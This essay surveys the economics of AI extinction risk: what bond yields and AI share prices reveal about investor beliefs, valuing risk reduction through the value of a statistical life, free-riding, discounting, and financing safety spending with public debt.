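In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect the two kinds to affect profits, growth or danger differently, but the change in yields alone does not show which of these they had in mind.

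### High rates from a race for wealth

A sharp rise in interest rates would not necessarily mean that investors expect extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes an economy in which AI will one day take over every job. The wages that workers used to earn will then go to families in proportion to the wealth they own on that day, so until then each family tries to become richer than the others.

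Families in the model all save more, so none gains an advantage over the others. At first, they save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. With so little left to spend, they would value an extra dollar today highly and lend it only at a high interest rate. They also prefer owning machines to lending money, because only the machines give them a claim on the future income from AI.

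The one-year interest rate is 9.85% under one set of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive and 16.34% under another. Without the race for wealth, both would be about 3%. Thirty-year rates rise to a little over 12%, but they would be between 5.7% and 7.2% even without the race, because people expect faster growth.

The model leaves out extinction, but competition over who will own the machines still raises interest rates in it. The annual risk of extinction would have to be between about 6% and 11% to raise a one-year rate of 3% by as much. An observer who took such a rise as a sign that people fear extinction could therefore be seeing only this competition.

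Maresca's later work reaches a different result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though AI raises growth from 2% to 11%. Most of the gains go to people who own risky assets. Those who buy safe bonds may become poorer, so they are willing to save at a very low interest rate. Interest rates could therefore be high, low or much the same as before even if investors expect dramatic change from AI.

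### The premium on AI shares

Share prices of AI companies are also possible evidence, but they are even harder to interpret. The shares would be worthless after extinction, so a high price can reflect only what investors expect if humanity survives. Even then, as Chow and colleagues explain, the profits may go to a company whose shares are not publicly traded, or a government may take them. Faster growth could also lower share prices by raising the interest rate at which investors discount later profits. If AI shares fall, investors may be more afraid of extinction, or they may expect smaller profits.

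Chen proposes separating some of these effects by comparing AI shares with other shares. AI agents wrote all of his paper after the preface, working from his outline, and he corrected a few errors by hand. In his model, AI shares cost more because they partly insure investors against a loss, as growth shares do in Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas's work. The loss comes from an AI "singularity", a sudden leap in productivity that makes the economy 50% larger but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter.

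This insurance pays out only if someone survives, so extinction risk makes it less valuable. The table shows how many dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |

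Adding a 20% chance of extinction reduces the ratio from 2.0 to 1.7. The ratio falls just as far with no extinction risk if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.8% instead of 1%. In both cases, the yearly chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8%, and the insurance pays only in that event. The share prices themselves differ by only 2% or 3%, so an investor who saw the premium shrink could hardly tell whether other investors had become more afraid of extinction or less convinced that a singularity was coming.

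## What the missing traders mean for pricing extinction risk from AI

Even if a government could infer from interest rates exactly how likely AI is to kill everyone, it would still not know how much to spend on lowering that risk, because that also depends on what extinction would destroy and whose losses count. For most harms, defenders of market rates can argue that investing the money and compensating later people works better than a low-return project. That argument fails if nobody is left to compensate. But living people would also lose their lives, and several writers have calculated how much the living should spend on lowering the risk for their own sake.

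### Nobody left to compensate

Suppose an AI company can save $100 million by skipping safety tests, but skipping them raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If it invests the saving at 3%, it will have $589 million in sixty years. Such a fund could compensate people made ill by a leak from a waste store. But if humanity goes extinct, there will be nobody to pay, and if it survives, the money will go to people whom the skipped tests did not harm. A chain of transfers also fails, because its last payment has to reach someone.

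The real alternative to spending on prevention now is spending on it later, and the market rate is still useful for making that choice. If the danger is at least 24 years away, a government could invest $100 million at 3% and have about $203 million to spend on prevention after 24 years. Waiting makes sense if research funded later can do as much good per dollar and will be ready in time.

Caplin and Leahy also assume that a project is too small to affect the rest of the economy. A research grant meets this condition, but a programme that removed a 1% yearly risk of extinction would not. In the earlier example, that risk raised the interest rate from 2% to 3%, so an analyst would have to know whether the programme will succeed before choosing which rate to evaluate it with.

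Their other assumption is that the project is certain to produce a benefit. A programme that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points makes no difference in 999 possible futures out of 1,000. For an ordinary risky project, an analyst can use the rate of return on an asset that does well and badly in the same circumstances. Here she would need an asset whose price depends on what happens after extinction, but every asset would be worthless then.

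### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from surveys.

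The price of cutting extinction risk follows by multiplication. If 340 million Americans each face a risk that is 0.1 percentage points lower, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the cut is worth

340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion

That is $10,000 per American, or about 12% of the country's annual output. It includes nothing for people in other countries or for anyone not yet born.

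This price comes partly from markets, because wages reflect workers' fear of their own deaths. Like any willingness to pay, it rises with wealth. European estimates are about half as high as American ones, although Europeans have more than half as much to lose by dying.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. They use risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Together, these estimates imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

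Shulman and Thornley estimate that a decade of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion and cut the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that cut would be worth $1.27 trillion if it came at once. They assume it comes after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost.

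The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, since nobody has measured what such precautions achieve, but the whole programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.062 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and on the same assumptions that part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Because the danger is close, the discount rate matters much less here than it did for the leak in year 150, and even a rate of 7% only halves the benefit.

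### How much risk, and how much spending?

The economist Charles Jones has studied two separate decisions about AI, and counting unborn people affects them differently. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal the following year, asked how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. He started from the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as

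v(c) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth that AI brings, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction (in the Ramsey rule, δ is pure time preference). With these figures g/δ is 10, so people should stop once v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

If η is 1, as for the patient saver, v(c) rises very slowly as people get richer and reaches 10 only after forty years, when consumption is 55 times higher and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If η is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and v(c) reaches 10 after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not run the AI at all in either case. Jones found that people could accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer, because longer lives lose their value more slowly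 than extra goods do.

The number of people and the discount rate both cancel out of this calculation, because the unborn people who might never live are also the ones who would enjoy the growth.

They do not cancel when people today pay for safety and later people share the benefit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway. In his main case, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, sets η to 2, and assumes people discount later well-being at 1% a year.

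Under these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on safety, purely for their own sake. For comparison, Jones notes that they gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

He then counted one future generation as large as today's population. The table's final row extends his equation to a hundred such generations.

| Whose lives count | Yearly spending on safety | Remaining risk of extinction |
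|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0% of GDP | 1.00% |
| People alive today | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The living and one later generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| The living and a hundred later generations | about 68% | about 0.50% |

Counting a hundred later generations would more than quadruple the spending but lower the risk by only another sixth of a percentage point, because the first dollars remove most of the risk that money can remove. If money could remove nearly all of the risk, the extra spending in the later rows would reduce it by more.

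Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which these quantities varied. On average, the living should spend 8.1% of GDP for their own sake, and in 65% of the simulations they should spend at least 1%. But in a third of them they should spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, spending is worthwhile if

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years) × (willingness to pay, in years of GDP) > 1

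The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety research is only a fifth as effective, the left side falls to 0.6, and the living should spend nothing. Counting one later generation at least triples the willingness to pay, which raises the left side to at least 1.8 and makes some spending worthwhile. In the simulations, counting that generation cut the share of cases with no spending from 33% to 15%.

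All these figures treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that this matches what societies are willing to pay. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest the sum may be too low, because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it. A calculation that treats safety as a separate purchase therefore leaves out part of the cost.

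### Free-riding among the living

If living people have so much to gain, the absence of the unborn cannot be the main reason they spend so little. Shulman and Thornley put spending to reduce catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on estimates from around 2020. That figure has surely risen since, but 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion.

Suppose a $340 million research programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth 10,000 times its cost to Americans together, but anyone who paid for it alone would gain only $10,000. It would be worth only $50 million to the 5,000 owners and employees of an AI company, so the company would not pay for it either. Everyone would rather someone else paid, which economists call free-riding. This would happen even if no more people were ever born. Jones suggests governments might tax AI chips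 and spend the revenue on safety research.

Governments can make everyone in their own country pay, but they can also free-ride on other governments. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so most of the lives that an American safety programme saves are abroad. Chevalier fears that if rich countries slowed their AI companies down, other countries might speed theirs up to win the business.

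Chevalier looked for evidence in spending on asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilisation. In 2022 an American spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid to test the technique. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an impact devastating the United States by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure from Jones's method is $7.5 million.

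Chevalier suggests that this tenfold gap may exist because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or do not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley add that few voters or politicians gain personally by campaigning against a risk that everyone shares. Free-riding between countries does not explain the gap, because the American lives at stake would alone have justified more spending. Public opposition does not explain it either, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

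Jones's main case gives a rough idea of how much the absence of the unborn adds to these failures. If current spending is close to zero, counting the living and one later generation would justify cutting the risk by 0.44 points. The interests of the living alone would justify 0.33 points, or three quarters of that cut. With a hundred later generations, the share is still about two thirds. On these assumptions, most of the missing risk reduction comes from living people's failure to act together in their own interest. That failure explains a much smaller share of the missing spending, because the last reductions in risk are so expensive.

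Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to extinction, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point. So once a government has bought the measures its citizens should want anyway, further measures reduce the risk by less.

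A sealed refuge is one exception. It might allow a few thousand people to survive and rebuild, which would do almost nothing for everyone else alive but could preserve the whole human future. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund such refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They think this figure could grow as people hear the arguments. In one survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But the amount would still measure how much living people care about later generations, as Marglin wanted, and not what those generations stand to lose.

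A government cannot simply include the unborn by multiplying their number by $10 million. If extinction would prevent ten billion later lives, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves ten million of them on average, valued at $100 trillion, or more than three years of American output. With ten trillion later lives, the figure is a thousand times higher. No one could pay such sums, so they cannot represent anyone's willingness to pay. Philosophers also disagree about whether preventing someone's existence harms them at all, and how much to add for the unborn depends on the answer.

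Shulman and Thornley think a policy that gave all those lives full weight would also lose voters' support, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. The 68% of GDP in the table illustrates their worry.

### What patience changes

Growiec and Prettner examine how the answer depends on pure time preference. They imagine a planner who can choose ordinary growth of 1.75% a year without risk, or an AI that takes over the economy's decisions and raises growth to as much as 40%, but may cause extinction. The table gives some of their results for 30% growth.

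| Pure time preference | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction, η = 1 | Same, η = 1.5 | Share of yearly consumption worth giving up to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 88% | 0.08% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 27% |

If η is 1, a patient planner accepts a larger chance of immediate extinction than an impatient one, because she gives more weight to the immense wealth that will follow if humanity survives. But she would also give up far more to prevent an extinction a century away than a planner who discounts at 5%, who would give up only about a quarter of consumption.

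Growiec and Prettner say that patience makes people accept more immediate risk, but their figures for η = 1.5 mostly show the reverse. At that value, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. An economy growing at 1.75% a year will also get close to the limit eventually, so a very patient planner has little reason to gamble on getting there sooner. For immediate extinction, η matters far more than patience does. At 3%, raising η from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%.

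An analyst can't avoid this ethical choice by taking the rate of pure time preference from the market, because interest rates also reflect savers' fear of their own deaths and of human extinction. Suppose consumption is not growing and the interest rate is 3%, because people prefer the present by 1% a year, have a 1% yearly chance of dying themselves, and think there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction. An analyst who enters 3% as pure time preference in Growiec and Prettner's model treats savers' fear of their own deaths as a reason to care less about people born later. She also counts the risk of extinction twice, because the model already includes it.

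These differences largely determine how much the unborn count. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue indefinitely with constant population and well-being. At a discount rate of 3% a year, well-being more than a century from now makes up about 5% of the total value of the future. At 1% it makes up 37%, and at 0.2% it makes up 82%. An analyst who includes every later generation but discounts their well-being at 3% therefore still gives most of them almost no weight.

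### Debt that survivors would repay

In one missing trade, the living would pay for safety and the unborn would pay them back. Public debt can do part of this. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, propose such an arrangement for climate change. Emitting greenhouse gases does more harm than stopping would cost, so stopping produces a gain that people can share. Broome and Foley argue that, with the right transfers, every generation can be better off.

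Living people would spend more on clean energy and less on ordinary investments such as factories and roads. They could consume as much as before, while later people would inherit less capital and more debt but a better climate. *A World Climate Bank* proposes financing part of the change with very long-term loans through an international institution that lenders trust.

The same method could pay for safety that costs more than it is worth to living people. Suppose a $5 trillion programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which living Americans value at $3.4 trillion. The government could tax them $3.4 trillion and borrow the remaining $1.6 trillion, refinancing the loan for fifty years. At 2% interest, the debt would grow to about $4.3 trillion, or about $12,700 for each of 340 million Americans alive then.

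Almost all the future people who repay the programme's cost would have existed without it, because it changes the outcome in only one possible future in a thousand. They would be like people who paid for fire insurance on a house that never burned down. They would pay about $12.7 million for each life saved, which is close to what American agencies accept today and may seem cheap if people are much richer by then. If humanity died out anyway, nobody would have to repay anything.

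Fear of extinction also makes the loan more expensive. If a 1% yearly risk raises the interest rate to 3%, the debt grows to about $7 trillion, or $20,600 per person. A programme that visibly reduced the danger would let the government refinance at a lower rate.

If parents offset the debt with larger bequests, as they do in Barro's model, it does not move the cost to later generations. Survivors might also refuse to repay, since they would keep their safety either way, and lenders who expected this would not lend. An established government has a reputation to protect, which is one reason to ask, as Arrhenius does in his response to *A World Climate Bank*, why existing governments could not do the job without a new bank. He adds that a government can threaten fossil fuel companies with new laws or nationalisation, which would make it cheaper to buy them out. A government that wanted to pay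 AI companies to delay a dangerous system would have the same advantage.

Arrhenius also points out that the usual standard of efficiency compares outcomes for the same people, whereas climate policy affects who will be born. Extinction makes the comparison harder because in one of the outcomes no later people exist. But most Americans who would benefit from prevention in the next decade are already alive, and government borrowing can ease disagreements among them. A 75-year-old has fewer years to lose than a 20-year-old and may vote against a tax that takes $10,000 from each. Borrowing lets the 20-year-old pay more of the cost over her working life.

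But later people can contribute only money, by repaying debt, and living lenders have to lend it first. If there are too few skilled safety researchers, borrowing another trillion dollars will mostly raise their salaries until universities and companies have trained more. Debt also doesn't stop countries from free-riding on each other's precautions.

A government also cannot learn from the bond market how much it should borrow for the sake of unborn people. Interest rates do not reflect how many later lives are at stake, so people alive today still have to decide how much those lives are worth.
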